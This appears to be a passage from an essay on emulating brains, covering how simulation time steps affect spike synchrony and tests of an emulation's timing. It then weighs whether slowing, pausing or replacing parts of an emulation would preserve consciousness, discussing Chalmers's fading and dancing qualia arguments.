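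Morrison and colleagues compared the methods' computing time by simulating 12,800 neurons with 15.6 million synapses. The grid method was faster if an error of more than 0.023 ms in spike times was acceptable. For smaller errors, the faster version of the precise method took less time because it could use longer steps. This threshold was lower when neurons received more spikes, since the precise method does extra computation for each one.

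They also repeated the test of Hansel and colleagues, measuring synchrony as

S = variance of the average voltage / average variance of the individual voltages

The synchrony measure S is 1 if all the neurons' voltages rise and fall together, and close to 0 if many neurons' voltages vary independently. The grid method produced considerable errors in S with a step of 0.031 ms, while the precise method was accurate with a step of 0.25 ms. Keeping the error in S to about 1% required spike times accurate to 0.01 ms or better. Even when the two methods had the same error in single neurons, the grid method had the larger error in synchrony.

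An emulation may not need 0.01 ms accuracy everywhere. The test neurons received constant input and had no noise, so small errors could build up over many cycles. The error in S also vanished as the network became asynchronous. Cortical neurons fire irregularly, with a natural jitter of 1 to 3 ms. But theories that require gamma synchrony depend on the moments when neurons synchronise, which is when the time grid causes the largest errors.

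Brette and colleagues tested a less regular network, in which 225 neurons received strong random input. They ran it with time steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms and with an event-driven method, using identical input each time. The choice of method could delay, cancel or create events in which most of the neurons fired together. If the goal is statistical fidelity, changing how often these events occur would be a serious error, but only shifting their timing would not.

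### Steps and delays in current simulators

A step of 0.1 ms is typical in neuroscience, as van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) note in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*. They used it to simulate the 77,169 neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface, with a shortest delay of one step. SpiNNaker, a computer designed for spiking networks, runs in real time only at a step of 1 ms, and had to run about 20 times slower to match the accuracy of the software simulator NEST at 0.1 ms. It also drops spikes when a processor stays busy too long, and changing the step would not remove this timing error.

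NEST offers both grid-bound neurons and neurons with precise spike times. Its demonstration of false synchrony uses a step of 0.031 ms and a delay of 0.25 ms. Brian, another simulator, does not calculate spike times within a step. A reply on its forum, *LIF spiking times*, explains that such calculations work for only a few neuron models and become complicated or inefficient in large networks. Brian can still be accurate with short steps. *EvtSNN* reports that Brian's voltages came close to those of its event-driven simulator at a step of 0.01 ms, but that firing patterns changed at 1 ms.

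Another reason simulated neurons with ion channels need short steps is that their voltage changes very quickly during a spike. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* uses a step of 0.005 ms and reports incorrect results at 0.05 ms. A more stable integration method could allow a longer step.

Morrison and colleagues suggest making spike times ten times as precise as the phenomenon of interest. For synchrony within about 1 ms, a sensible starting point for an emulation is therefore a step of 0.1 ms or less, with precise spike times wherever the neuron model allows them. The step must also be no longer than either the shortest delay or the period after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. With a long step, the program may miss a spike because the voltage rises above threshold and falls back between checks.

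### Events can keep timing or lose it

Event-abstracted emulations omit the electrical process behind a spike but can preserve its timing. Muzy (2026), in *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins*, defines an event as a time-stamped occurrence that changes a system's state. The time stamp can have as many digits as the computer can store, whereas a detailed model on a 0.1 ms grid rounds spike times with an error of about 0.03 ms.

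A precisely recorded spike time can still be inaccurate. If a simplified neuron fires 2 ms too late, recording the time to 14 digits does not correct the error. Event-driven hardware does not guarantee precise timing either. Muzy notes that chips such as Intel's Loihi compute with spikes but still rely partly on clocks and fixed schedules.

A program loses timing information when it reduces events to counts or to their order alone. Suppose neurons A, B and C fire at 1.2, 1.4 and 9 ms. A program that counts spikes in 1 ms bins records that A and B fired together, but not which came first. If a program stores only the order A, B, C, it does not record that A and B nearly coincided while C fired much later. Neither record is enough for a theory that depends on both coincidence and order.

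Losing the order of spikes within a time step can also change what the emulation learns. Brette and colleagues describe a neuron that receives three spikes within one step and fires. If the simulation records only the step, all three spikes seem to have contributed, so all three synapses strengthen. With exact times, the neuron may have fired after the second spike, in which case the third synapse should weaken. In their simulations of a neuron with 1,000 changeable synapses, some synapses strengthened at one precision and weakened at another. These differences also affected the neuron's average firing rate, which small timing errors usually change little.

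### A published result that depended on the step

In 2006 Eugene Izhikevich published a model of 1,000 neurons that formed "polychronous" groups, which fire in repeatable patterns because spikes take different times to travel between neurons. If spikes from neuron A take 8 ms to reach neuron D and spikes from neuron B take 3 ms, D receives both at once when B fires 5 ms after A. Izhikevich linked these groups to attention and consciousness. The model also produced gamma rhythms.

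The model used a 1 ms step. Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, found that the model's voltages often reached about 1,000 mV, a sign that the integration was unstable. They then made two versions. One calculated the voltage every 0.1 ms but kept spikes on the 1 ms grid, and the other put spikes and delays on a 0.1 ms grid as well.

| | Original | Finer integration, spikes on 1 ms grid | Finer integration, spikes on 0.1 ms grid |
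|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate (spikes a second) | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Strongest rhythm | about 40 Hz | about 27 Hz | about 25 Hz |
| Fano factor, 0.5 ms windows | 12.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Polychronous groups | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

The Fano factor is the variance of the population's spike count divided by its mean. It is 1 if neurons fire independently at random, and higher if they tend to fire together.

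The original model had two separate errors. Unstable integration had produced the 40 Hz peak, which disappeared when the integration improved, even though the spikes were still on the 1 ms grid. The excess synchrony and most of the groups disappeared only with the finer grid. Average firing rates hardly differed between the two new versions, so comparing rates would not have revealed the almost ninetyfold difference in the number of groups.

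The comparison is imperfect. In the original model, a spike acts on its target for one time step, so a shorter step would have weakened every synapse. Pauli and colleagues had to raise the maximum synaptic strength from 10 to 85 mV to compensate. The number of groups also depends on the program used to find them, which had errors too. Still, anyone who took the original model's 40 Hz rhythm as evidence for a gamma theory would have been relying on a numerical error.

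### Testing an emulation's timing

The first test is to halve the time step and run the emulation again. The network is chaotic, so individual spikes will differ between runs, and the engineer should compare statistics instead. If spikes can occur only at time steps, each halving should roughly halve the remaining error. For example, a measure of synchrony that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and then to 0.34 will probably converge to about 0.32. The physical strength and duration of each synapse's effect must stay the same across runs, and every step size must allow every delay to be represented exactly.

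Testing each step size requires several runs with different random numbers. When Pauli and colleagues ran an exact copy of Izhikevich's model 100 times, 87 runs settled into a rhythm near 60 Hz and 13 into one near 40 Hz. A version with the same equations but different programming details nearly reversed these proportions. Comparing single runs at each step size could therefore show a large difference unrelated to the step size, or hide a real effect of changing it.

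The second test compares the emulation with recordings from the original brain. Van Albada and colleagues compared simulators using the distributions of firing rates, the variability of the intervals between spikes, and the correlations between neurons. They measured variability as the standard deviation of a neuron's intervals divided by their mean, which is 0 for a perfectly regular neuron and about 1 for one that fires at random. Their reference was a NEST simulation with precise spike times. The engineer would use the recordings as the reference instead, and should also compare the spectrum, which shows the strength of each rhythm.

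The engineer should repeat this comparison in several states, such as waking and deep sleep, because a fault may be visible in only one. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* compares two versions of Izhikevich's model in five network states. Its companion, *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, checks the code and the calculations first, which makes it easier to trace any remaining difference to its cause.

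In the third test, the engineer shifts every recorded spike by a random amount within a small window and sees which statistics change. If pairs of spikes coincide exactly, independent shifts of up to 0.5 ms either way leave every pair within 1 ms, but shifts of up to 5 ms leave only 19% of pairs that close. Synchrony that is precise to a few milliseconds should therefore survive the small shifts and mostly disappear with the large ones. If a statistic drops sharply after shifts of half a step, it probably depends on the grid, although some real neurons are precise enough to produce the same result. Repeating the test with a shorter step would distinguish these two causes.

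To test whether false coincidences made other neurons fire, the engineer has to shift spikes while the emulation is running, because shifting them afterward cannot show this. One way is to change each delay by a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5 ms, which keeps the average delay the same. This requires precise spike times or time steps much shorter than 1 ms. If firing rates or rhythms then change sharply, coincidences finer than a millisecond were driving the network.

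| What the engineer sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Synchrony changes when the step is halved, but firing rates do not | Spikes or delays on too coarse a grid |
| Voltages reach impossible values, or a rhythm moves when only the integration improves | Unstable integration |
| The spectrum of the spikes has a sharp peak at 1,000 Hz, or every second 0.5 ms window is empty | A 1 ms grid |
| Neurons fire more regularly than in the recordings | Too little noise or too steady an input |
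| Firing rates are right, but correlations are too weak | Missing shared inputs, or too much independent jitter |
| Two areas synchronise with the wrong lag | Wrong delays between them |
| Synapses drift to different strengths at different step sizes | Lost or altered spike order |

A wrong delay would pass the first test because it stays wrong at every step size. A false rhythm, such as a 40 Hz peak from unstable integration, might pass the second if it happened to match the recordings. The engineer therefore needs both tests, and should refine the integration and the spike grid separately to find which one causes the error.

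## Running an emulation slower, faster or with pauses

Shorter time steps make an emulation more accurate but slower, because the computer has more steps to calculate. Simulated time, as counted inside the emulation, then differs from wall-clock time, the physical time that passes. At one thousandth of real speed, a gamma cycle that lasts 25 ms in simulated time takes 25 seconds of wall-clock time.

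A single processor also has to update neurons one after another, even if they fire at the same simulated moment. Suppose it takes a microsecond to update each of 100,000 neurons, and each step represents 0.1 ms. A step then takes 0.1 seconds, so the emulation runs at one thousandth of real speed. If the first and last neurons to be updated fire in the same simulated step, the processor still updates them 0.1 seconds apart. If the last neuron fires in one step and the first fires in the next, their updates are only a microsecond apart, although the spikes are 0.1 ms apart in simulated time.

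### Which kind of simultaneity the theories need

Gamma binding, the dynamic core hypothesis and Llinás's theory are about brains, which run only in physical time, so their statements about milliseconds don't specify whether simulated or physical time matters in an emulation.

If synchrony matters because of its effects, the timing that matters is in simulated time. The program adds up a neuron's inputs according to their simulated arrival times, so a volley of 25 spikes makes the neuron fire however long the processor takes to deliver them. It combines the two inputs to Llinás's layer 5 cells in the same way. The measures used to find a dynamic core also compare the states of neurons at the same simulated moment.

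Singer and Melloni's theory is harder to apply because it describes consciousness as synchrony. In the example above, a volley that is perfectly synchronous in simulated time may take 0.1 seconds of physical time, the length of four gamma cycles in a living brain. Anyone who holds this theory has to decide whether such a volley still counts as synchronous.

### The argument from order and ratio

The main argument for simulated time is that slowing the whole emulation preserves the order of its internal events and the ratios between their durations. A sensation that lasts 20 gamma cycles still lasts 20 cycles. Thoughts, memories and reports slow by the same factor, so the emulated person has no internal clock that could reveal the change.

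In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) examines this argument through an imaginary woman, Simone. Probes record all her neural activity from birth to death, and programmers use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds, with some runs finishing in under an hour and others taking decades. Many people conclude that every run contains the same experiences and that the lives are equally good or bad for the person living them.

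Mogensen grants that the simulations are conscious but doubts that their speed is irrelevant. Whether two runs feel alike at every moment depends on how their moments are paired. Half an hour after the start, a fast copy may be middle-aged while a slow one is a newborn, so they are very different if paired by wall-clock time. Pairing them by simulated time removes the difference, but assumes that simulated time is what counts. If any pairing is allowed, a mind with almost no memory that spends two seconds in constant pain would match one that spends one second in the same pain, although two seconds is surely worse.

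A second defence of simulated time starts from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a sequence of steps but no durations. If the mind is a computation of this kind, its speed should make no difference. Mogensen replies that the lack of durations is a known limitation of the model. Experience unfolds in time, so a model without time is probably incomplete.

These replies show that speed might affect how much experience an emulation has, but not that a slow emulation has none. If wall-clock time measures how bad a pain is, a headache that feels one minute long to an emulation running at one thousandth of real speed is as bad as an ordinary headache lasting nearly 17 hours. Mogensen finds this measure more plausible than it first appears, but also takes seriously the possibility that neither wall-clock nor subjective duration matters in itself.

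But preserving the order of spikes and the ratios of the intervals between them can't be enough for consciousness. A printed list of every spike time in a brain preserves both, and few people would call the list conscious. Campero and colleagues similarly compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the algorithm on a wall. A defender of simulated time therefore also needs to require that each state of the emulation cause the next.

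Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop a condition of this kind. A simulation must have internal states that physically affect what it does next, and these states must respond to interventions as the brain's would. It isn't enough that an observer can read the computer's memory as a brain. If consciousness depends only on this causal organisation, a simulation with the same organisation is conscious. Uniform slowing seems to leave the organisation intact, because silencing an emulated neuron has the same later effects at any speed. But Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation may not be conscious if consciousness depends on something else, such as electromagnetic fields.

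### Electromagnetic fields

In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) proposes that consciousness is information encoded in the brain's overall electromagnetic field, which EEG and MEG measure. He distinguishes two ways of integrating information. A logic gate's output depends on both of its inputs, but the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears, so no single physical state contains everything that went into the result. In a field, contributions from many sources combine at every point at the same moment.

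McFadden estimates that the field of one firing neuron extends only about 80 micrometres and reaches at most about 200 other neurons. Physical synchrony matters in this account because the fields of neurons that fire together reinforce one another, while the fields of neurons that fire at different times tend to cancel. A processor that updates neurons one by one would not produce the combined field, even if it stored every spike time correctly. Running it at full speed would not change this, because a chip's field depends on its own circuits.

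Hunt and Jones, in *Fields or firings?* (2023), also argue that fields may be the primary seat of consciousness. They distinguish synchrony between fields from synchrony between spikes, since rhythms of different frequencies can align within a field. Their best evidence is that fields affect neurons without synapses. In one experiment they describe, Chiang and colleagues cut a slice of mouse hippocampus in two. A slow wave of activity still crossed the cut at its usual speed of 0.1 metres a second until the gap reached 400 micrometres. An opposing electric field also blocked the wave.

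Koch was sceptical when Hunt interviewed him in 2020. He pointed out that a stethoscope picks up the sounds of a beating heart, but there is no evidence that the body uses those sounds for anything. The experiments on hippocampal slices partly address his objection, because the fields there do affect neurons. But this shows only that an accurate emulation may have to include those effects, not that the field itself is conscious. A programmer can include them by calculating the field from the simulated currents and adding its influence to each neuron's voltage, all in simulated time.

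Hunt and Jones reject spike synchrony as an explanation of binding partly because it occurs in unconscious people. But the large EEG waves of deep sleep and seizures are themselves synchronised fields, so proponents of a field theory have to explain why these waves don't produce a particularly unified experience. If a neuron's field fades within a fraction of a millimetre, as McFadden estimates, distant regions have to rely on spikes to coordinate their fields, and the spikes, rather than the fields, may be responsible for binding.

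### Physical causes and large-scale patterns

Integrated information theory objects to conventional computers because of the causal structure of their hardware, not because of fields or speed. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 version of this objection by Findlay and colleagues. A faster processor would not resolve the objection, but slow hardware with the right causal structure might. Tononi's window of tens to hundreds of milliseconds reflects how long neurons take to affect one another, so slower components would presumably have a longer window.

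The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith stresses the large-scale dynamic patterns of nervous systems, including waves and oscillations that involve much more than signals passing from one neuron to the next. On such a view, a serial computer may lack these patterns themselves. During a gamma rhythm, activity physically rises and falls across a region of the brain. In the computer, numbers represent that rise and fall, while the physical activity of the circuits follows the processor's cycle of fetching and storing data.

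A defender of simulated time can reply that the brain's patterns matter because of their effects on cells, and that an emulation can calculate those effects. Campero and colleagues describe Godfrey-Smith's position as a fine-grained functionalism, the view that function matters down to a very detailed level. They class this kind of objection as a serious practical obstacle to digital consciousness, not a proof that it is impossible. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much detail an emulation could leave out and still perform the same functions.

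### Uniform slowing and speeding up

Slowing every part of an emulation by the same factor is the easiest case for the simulated-time view, and it may be acceptable even on some physical views. The electric field in a brain depends almost entirely on the currents at that moment. If special hardware reproduced those currents at a tenth of the speed, the field would go through the same sequence of patterns, and neurons that fired together would still fire together. McFadden's theory might allow that. Hunt and Jones's theory is harder to apply because it ties a conscious entity's boundaries in space and time to its slowest shared rhythm.

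Speeding up an emulation also preserves the order of spikes and the ratios between their intervals, but at high enough speeds the distance between parts of the computer becomes a problem. At a million times real speed, a 25 ms gamma cycle takes 25 nanoseconds, in which light travels 7.5 metres. A 10 ms delay between two brain areas becomes 10 nanoseconds, so the hardware for those areas could be no more than about 3 metres apart. If it were farther apart, spikes would arrive late unless the whole emulation waited for them.

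### Pauses between steps and within a cycle

After a digital emulation finishes a time step, its memory holds the state of every neuron at one simulated moment. If the computer stops there and later continues from the same numbers, the rest of the run is the same as it would have been without the pause. Campero and colleagues quote a puzzle from their co-author Derek Shiller about whether an experience paused midway for 1,000 years would stretch over the whole millennium, or whether the subject would feel nothing in that time.

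The second answer is more plausible, because nothing happens in the emulation during the pause. But ordinary running also contains pauses. In the example of 100,000 neurons, the processor works on each neuron for a microsecond and leaves it unchanged for the rest of the 0.1 seconds. If experience requires change, the emulation's experience might be full of tiny gaps.

The subject would not necessarily notice the pauses. Mogensen points out that an experience of something continuous need not itself be continuous, just as an experience of something round need not be round. Each brief moment of experience could represent a short stretch of the recent past. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) explores a similar idea for a hypothetical conscious language model, whose subjective time might consist of separate, complete moments that each contain a representation of earlier ones.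 The paper's descriptions of such time come from role-play by a language model, so they illustrate the possibility but are not evidence for it.

The essay *implementational considerations for digital consciousness* raises a further doubt by describing a machine that repeatedly takes in a frozen brain and produces a new frozen brain in the next state. The series of brains might have no unified experience even if functionalism is true. The essay extends this doubt to computers that store the same data in different places as a program runs. An engineer could partly address this by giving each emulated neuron a fixed place in the hardware.

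A pause within a gamma cycle makes no extra difference in simulated time if the whole machine stops together, but it matters if only part of the machine stops. The leaky neuron described earlier needs 10 mV to fire and receives 25 spikes worth 0.5 mV each. If 12 spikes arrive and the senders then stall for 10 ms while the receiver keeps leaking, only 0.8 mV of the first 6 mV remains. The other 13 spikes bring the total to 7.3 mV, so the neuron doesn't fire. This could happen on analog hardware, where the voltage is a real electrical charge that continues to leak.

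If consciousness requires physical synchrony, the timing of a complete pause would also matter, because pausing halfway through a volley would separate spikes that should coincide. Pausing between volleys would leave each one intact.

### Running the parts at different times

Two parts of an emulation can run on different days and still affect each other normally. Suppose every signal takes at least 10 ms to cross between the hemispheres. A computer could calculate 10 ms of the left hemisphere on Monday and the same 10 ms of the right hemisphere on Tuesday, exchange their spikes, and start the next 10 ms on Wednesday. One second of simulated time would take 200 days, but every spike would have its usual causes and effects.

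In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines scientists who keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by controlling its neurons. An accident splits the brain in two. The scientists plan to reconnect the hemispheres with wires, until someone objects that the delay added by the wires would garble the pattern of firing. They decide instead to give each hemisphere a recording of the impulses it would have received from the other.

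The hemispheres no longer need to be in the same laboratory or to run on the same day. A colleague, Cassander, asks whether the man still has the experience when they are separated like this, but the others reply that neither hemisphere could detect the difference. Over the next ten centuries, their successors divide the brain further, until each neuron has its own bath and attendant. One attendant then realises that if none of the abandoned conditions matters, a single neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough to produce every possible experience. This conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the conditions must matter.

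In Zuboff's story, the scientists remove the causal connection between the hemispheres before they run them on different days, so the story doesn't show that the missing condition is physical synchrony. Someone can reject the recordings and still accept the emulation that alternates between Monday and Tuesday, because its hemispheres affect each other. This is probably the best reply for a defender of simulated time, because it avoids Zuboff's conclusion without relying on wall-clock time.

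Other thought experiments test the causal condition more directly. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) ask whether playing recorded spikes back into the same neurons would restore the original experience. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a "de-integrated brain", much like the brain with blocked synapses that Tononi considers unconscious. In practice, an engineer might test one emulated region by feeding it a recording of its usual input. If causal connections matter, this test doesn't recreate the whole brain's experience, even if every spike in that region is correct.

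Computers can also alternate between several emulations. On the simulated-time view, each one would merely have many short pauses. But Shiller (2025) argues in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that it is unclear how many minds would exist when hardware interweaves computations like this. Clusters of graphics processors already do so for chatbot conversations. He describes one coherent view that allows many minds and another that allows at most one.

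### A body or world at normal speed

The argument from order and ratio applies only to events that change speed by the same factor. If a slowed emulation receives live sound and video, outside events speed up relative to its thoughts.

| Running speed | Wall-clock length of a 25 ms gamma cycle | Simulated length of a spoken word that lasts half a second |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of real speed | 25 seconds | 0.5 ms |
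| One twentieth of real speed | 0.5 seconds | 25 ms |
| Real speed | 25 ms | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 times real speed | 0.025 ms | More than 8 minutes |

If an emulation ran at one thousandth of real speed, a spoken word would be over within a small fraction of one of its gamma cycles. A musical note at 440 Hz would reach its emulated ear at 440,000 Hz, far above the range of human hearing. It could not make sense of either. Playing recordings at reduced speed would restore perception, but the emulation still could not reply to someone or catch a ball in time. A slow emulation therefore needs a simulated body and surroundings that slow down with it.

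When an emulation controls a real body, its wall-clock timing is part of its task. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time* (2023), make this point with the Atari version of *Pac-Man*. The console had to supply each line of the picture as the television drew it, once every 63.6 microseconds. A correct result that came too early or too late would have ruined the game. Ritchie and Klein conclude that an explanation of such a system has to include physical time as well as the sequence of operations.

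For the same reason, an emulation connected to living tissue needs more than the right average speed. If one step finishes 5 ms late, its spikes reach the tissue a fifth of a 40 Hz cycle late, so variation in computing time has the same effect as spike jitter. Muzy distinguishes models that run offline, which can take as long as they need, from systems in which a computer and a living brain continuously affect each other. In the second kind, the delays of the sensors, the computer and the stimulator all have to fit the brain's timing.

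### What real-time hardware would settle

Hardware that ran in real time would remove the mismatch with the outside world. It would also make events that are simultaneous in the simulation nearly simultaneous in physical time. With steps of 0.1 ms, a real-time computer has to finish each step within 0.1 ms of physical time, so even a serial processor would update all the neurons in a step within 0.1 ms of one another. Gamma synchrony needs much less precision than that, so someone who thinks consciousness requires physical synchrony between the computer's updates could accept such a machine.

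Running an emulation in real time would not be enough to satisfy integrated information theory, because a fast chip can still share one processor among many neurons. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller uses "enbrainment" for the degree to which separate pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of an algorithm. Neuromorphic chips could have high enbrainment if each emulated neuron had its own circuit. If those circuits also acted on one another directly, the chip might come closer to the causal structure that integrated information theory requires.

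Field theorists would instead require the hardware to generate a suitable electromagnetic field. McFadden's *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025) proposes hybrid computers that combine digital circuits with processing in a field. Hunt and Jones likewise allow that an artificial brain could have a mind if it replicated the fields of a living one. An ordinary neuromorphic chip would not replicate those fields merely by producing the right spikes at the right speed.

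Given the same simulated inputs and random numbers, a digital emulation would describe its experience in the same words whether it ran at full speed or a thousand times slower. The reports of an emulation running in real time therefore could not show that physical timing matters to consciousness.

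## Replacing neurons with units that keep rates but not timing

An emulation's reports are central to the best-known argument that consciousness does not depend on what a brain is made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels.

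Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each state depends on earlier states and outside input. The grain is fine enough if the organisation at that grain determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser level might be enough too.

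### Fading qualia

The first argument assumes that the principle is false and draws out the consequences:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of a person has the same functional organisation as the person but no experience.
2. A series of intermediate systems connects the two, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does exactly what the neuron did. All of them therefore behave in the same way.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
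4. Sudden loss is implausible, because swapping one neuron would switch a whole field of experience on or off. No known basic law of nature has such jumps.
5. If experience fades, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees a faint pink while insisting that he sees bright red. Joe is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences, which is also implausible.
6. The silicon copy is therefore probably conscious.

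The philosopher John Searle suggested that such a person might notice the loss but be unable to say so, and would listen in horror as their own voice described a red object. Chalmers replies that Joe could not form the belief that he had lost anything. His remaining neurons do what they did before, and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did, so nothing in his brain could correspond to the horror.

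### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not show that the copy's experiences are like the original's, since the copy might see blue where the person sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series into ten stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. Chalmers then imagines that surgeons build the chips for that stage as a backup circuit in the person's head, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.

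Flipping the switch should then change the person's experience from one colour to another and back. But the functional organisation stays the same, so the person never remarks on the change or even pauses. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could pay full attention to such a change and miss it.

He adds that if experience depended on details with no functional role, our own qualia might change all the time without our noticing, because the molecules in our neurons constantly change.

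### A unit that keeps only the rate

Both arguments require replacements that do exactly what the neurons did. Suppose the surgeons instead use a cheaper unit that fires the right number of spikes in each 100 ms window, but at random times within the window. They use these units to replace neurons in the group of 100 from the coincidence-detection example. Each neuron in that group fires 10 times a second, locked to a 40 Hz rhythm, and a target neuron fires if at least 20 spikes from the group arrive within 5 ms.

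If each neuron skips cycles independently, the volleys average 25 spikes but vary in size, so the target fires on about 90% of cycles before any neurons are replaced. Each replacement removes an average of 0.25 spikes from every volley, and the new unit's scattered spikes add back only 0.05 in the same 5 ms window.

| Share of the group replaced | Average spikes in the window around a volley | Cycles on which the target fires | Target's firing rate (spikes a second) | Pairs in the group that are still locked |
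|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 90% | 36 | 100% |
| 1% | 24.8 | 89% | 36 | 98% |
| 10% | 23 | 80% | 32 | 81% |
| 50% | 15 | 10% | 4 | 25% |
| 100% | 5 | almost none | almost 0 | 0 |

The group's spike count per 100 ms stays the same from the first row to the last, but the target's firing rate falls little at first and then drops almost to zero. At 50% replacement, the group's combined rhythm still has half its original amplitude, but the target fires at a ninth of its original rate. This collapse might come sooner in a real circuit. If the target cells include the inhibitory neurons that maintain the rhythm, their silence would also desynchronize neurons that the surgeons had not replaced.

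### If timing affects what downstream neurons do

In the example, the rate unit changes the activity of the target and every neuron that depends on it. The person might then confuse the parts of a scene, fail to see something, or say that the world had gone dim. The replacement does not preserve the functional organisation, so Chalmers's arguments do not apply to it.

A synchrony theorist can therefore say, without accepting a case like Joe's, that the person's experience fades. Chalmers allows that experience fades as people fall asleep, and he doesn't find this strange because their functioning changes too.

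Chalmers's arguments do support replacing neurons with units that also keep their timing, though these units don't have to match every spike exactly. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes Chalmers's reply that neurons are noisy, so an artificial duplicate only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done. A unit with a cortical neuron's natural jitter of 1 to 3 ms would stay in that range, but one that scattered its spikes over 100 ms would not.

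### If timing affects nothing downstream

Some targets might respond equally well to scattered spikes, either because their average input is already near threshold or because they add up spikes over 100 ms.

If every target were like this, spike timing would have no functional role, and the surgeons could replace the whole group without changing what the person did or said. Chalmers's first argument would then apply to synchrony. Someone who holds that consciousness is synchrony would have to say either that the person's experience faded while they still described it as vivid, or that it vanished when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron. The alternative is to give up the claim that consciousness requires synchrony.

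The choice is easier for anyone who thinks synchrony matters only for its effects, as in Crick and Koch's 2003 account, because a replacement that keeps those effects is missing nothing important.

Probably few neurons in a real brain are completely unaffected by timing, though, since spike order affects learning. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, suggests counting a neuron's changes to its own state as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond later. By that standard, a rate unit that disrupts learning has already changed the functional organisation, even if nobody can observe the change yet.

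### If other circuits compensate

In an intermediate case, the rate units disturb their targets but something else compensates. Neurons can regulate their own activity, so a target that had gone quiet might strengthen its synapses. Once the surgeons have replaced the whole group, synapses 2.5 to 3 times as strong would return the target to about 36 spikes a second.

This compensation restores the target's firing rate, but the rate no longer indicates that the inputs are synchronised, because the compensated target also responds to scattered inputs that the original would have ignored. A person with many such neurons might do well with simple scenes but make mistakes with overlapping objects, especially if the neurons for different objects differ in timing but not in rate. Chalmers's condition covers everything a system is disposed to do, including what it would do in scenes it never encounters,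 so passing ordinary tests is not enough to meet it.

An engineer could compensate more completely, for instance by adding explicit gates that take over the routing. If the person's behaviour then stayed the same in every possible situation, the synchrony theorist would again have to accept that experience can fade without any sign, but could defend this more easily. Chalmers's reply to Searle depended on every part of Joe doing what it had always done. A compensated brain has new processes, and one of them might correspond to a belief that something is wrong, even if it never affects speech.

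Matching behaviour would not be enough for Kanai and Ma to count the compensated brain as equivalent, because their condition also covers interventions on its internal parts. If an experimenter delivered ten spikes at once to the original target, its voltage would rise by 5 mV and it would not fire. The same ten spikes would raise the compensated target's voltage by at least 12.5 mV and make it fire. Whether that difference matters to consciousness depends on which internal effects are relevant, which Kanai and Ma leave to particular theories.

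### Whether someone could fail to notice

Several critics accept that the replacements work perfectly but dispute what Chalmers says about noticing. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue that Chalmers's dancing argument relies on confusing a change in experience with experiencing a change. One physical system sees red before the switch and a partly different system sees blue after it, but it does not follow that either system experiences the change from red to blue.

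Van Heuveln and colleagues' best support for this comes from memory. To notice a change, a person has to compare the present colour with the remembered one. They suggest that people remember a colour by reactivating some of the mechanisms they used to see it. If those mechanisms are now silicon, the person sees a blue apple and also remembers it as blue, so its colour never seems to change.

Chalmers anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that replacing half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a difference, so he limits the switch to about a tenth of the brain. Colour vision may also depend on a much smaller area. But the point about memory still applies to a small replacement if it includes the mechanisms that recall colour.

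Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, also doubts that the result is absurd. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals after the switch, introspection might well miss a real difference. The signals would be the same if timing affected nothing downstream. A visual area could then lose its synchrony without changing what it sends forward, and the person could not detect the loss.

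These objections help a synchrony theorist less against the fading qualia argument than against the dancing qualia argument. The point about memory explains why Joe would not notice his colours becoming paler, but not why he calls a faint pink vivid while looking at it. Chalmers once considered the dancing argument stronger, but he now prefers the fading one, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

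The fading argument's own weak point is the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe's mind. People with blindness denial insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's (2023) objection that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which seems a good reason to call it impaired. Calling Joe healthy because he is functionally normal assumes that only function matters, which is what the argument is meant to prove. This objection seems right, although Mogensen thinks someone may be able to repair the argument.

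Mogensen's own proposal avoids both the sudden loss and the fading of experience. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of synchronised activity across living brain tissue. Partway through the replacement, there may be no fact about whether the mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain. It would then be indeterminate whether Joe has his original, vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a fainter one. He would never be clearly wrong about what he was experiencing.

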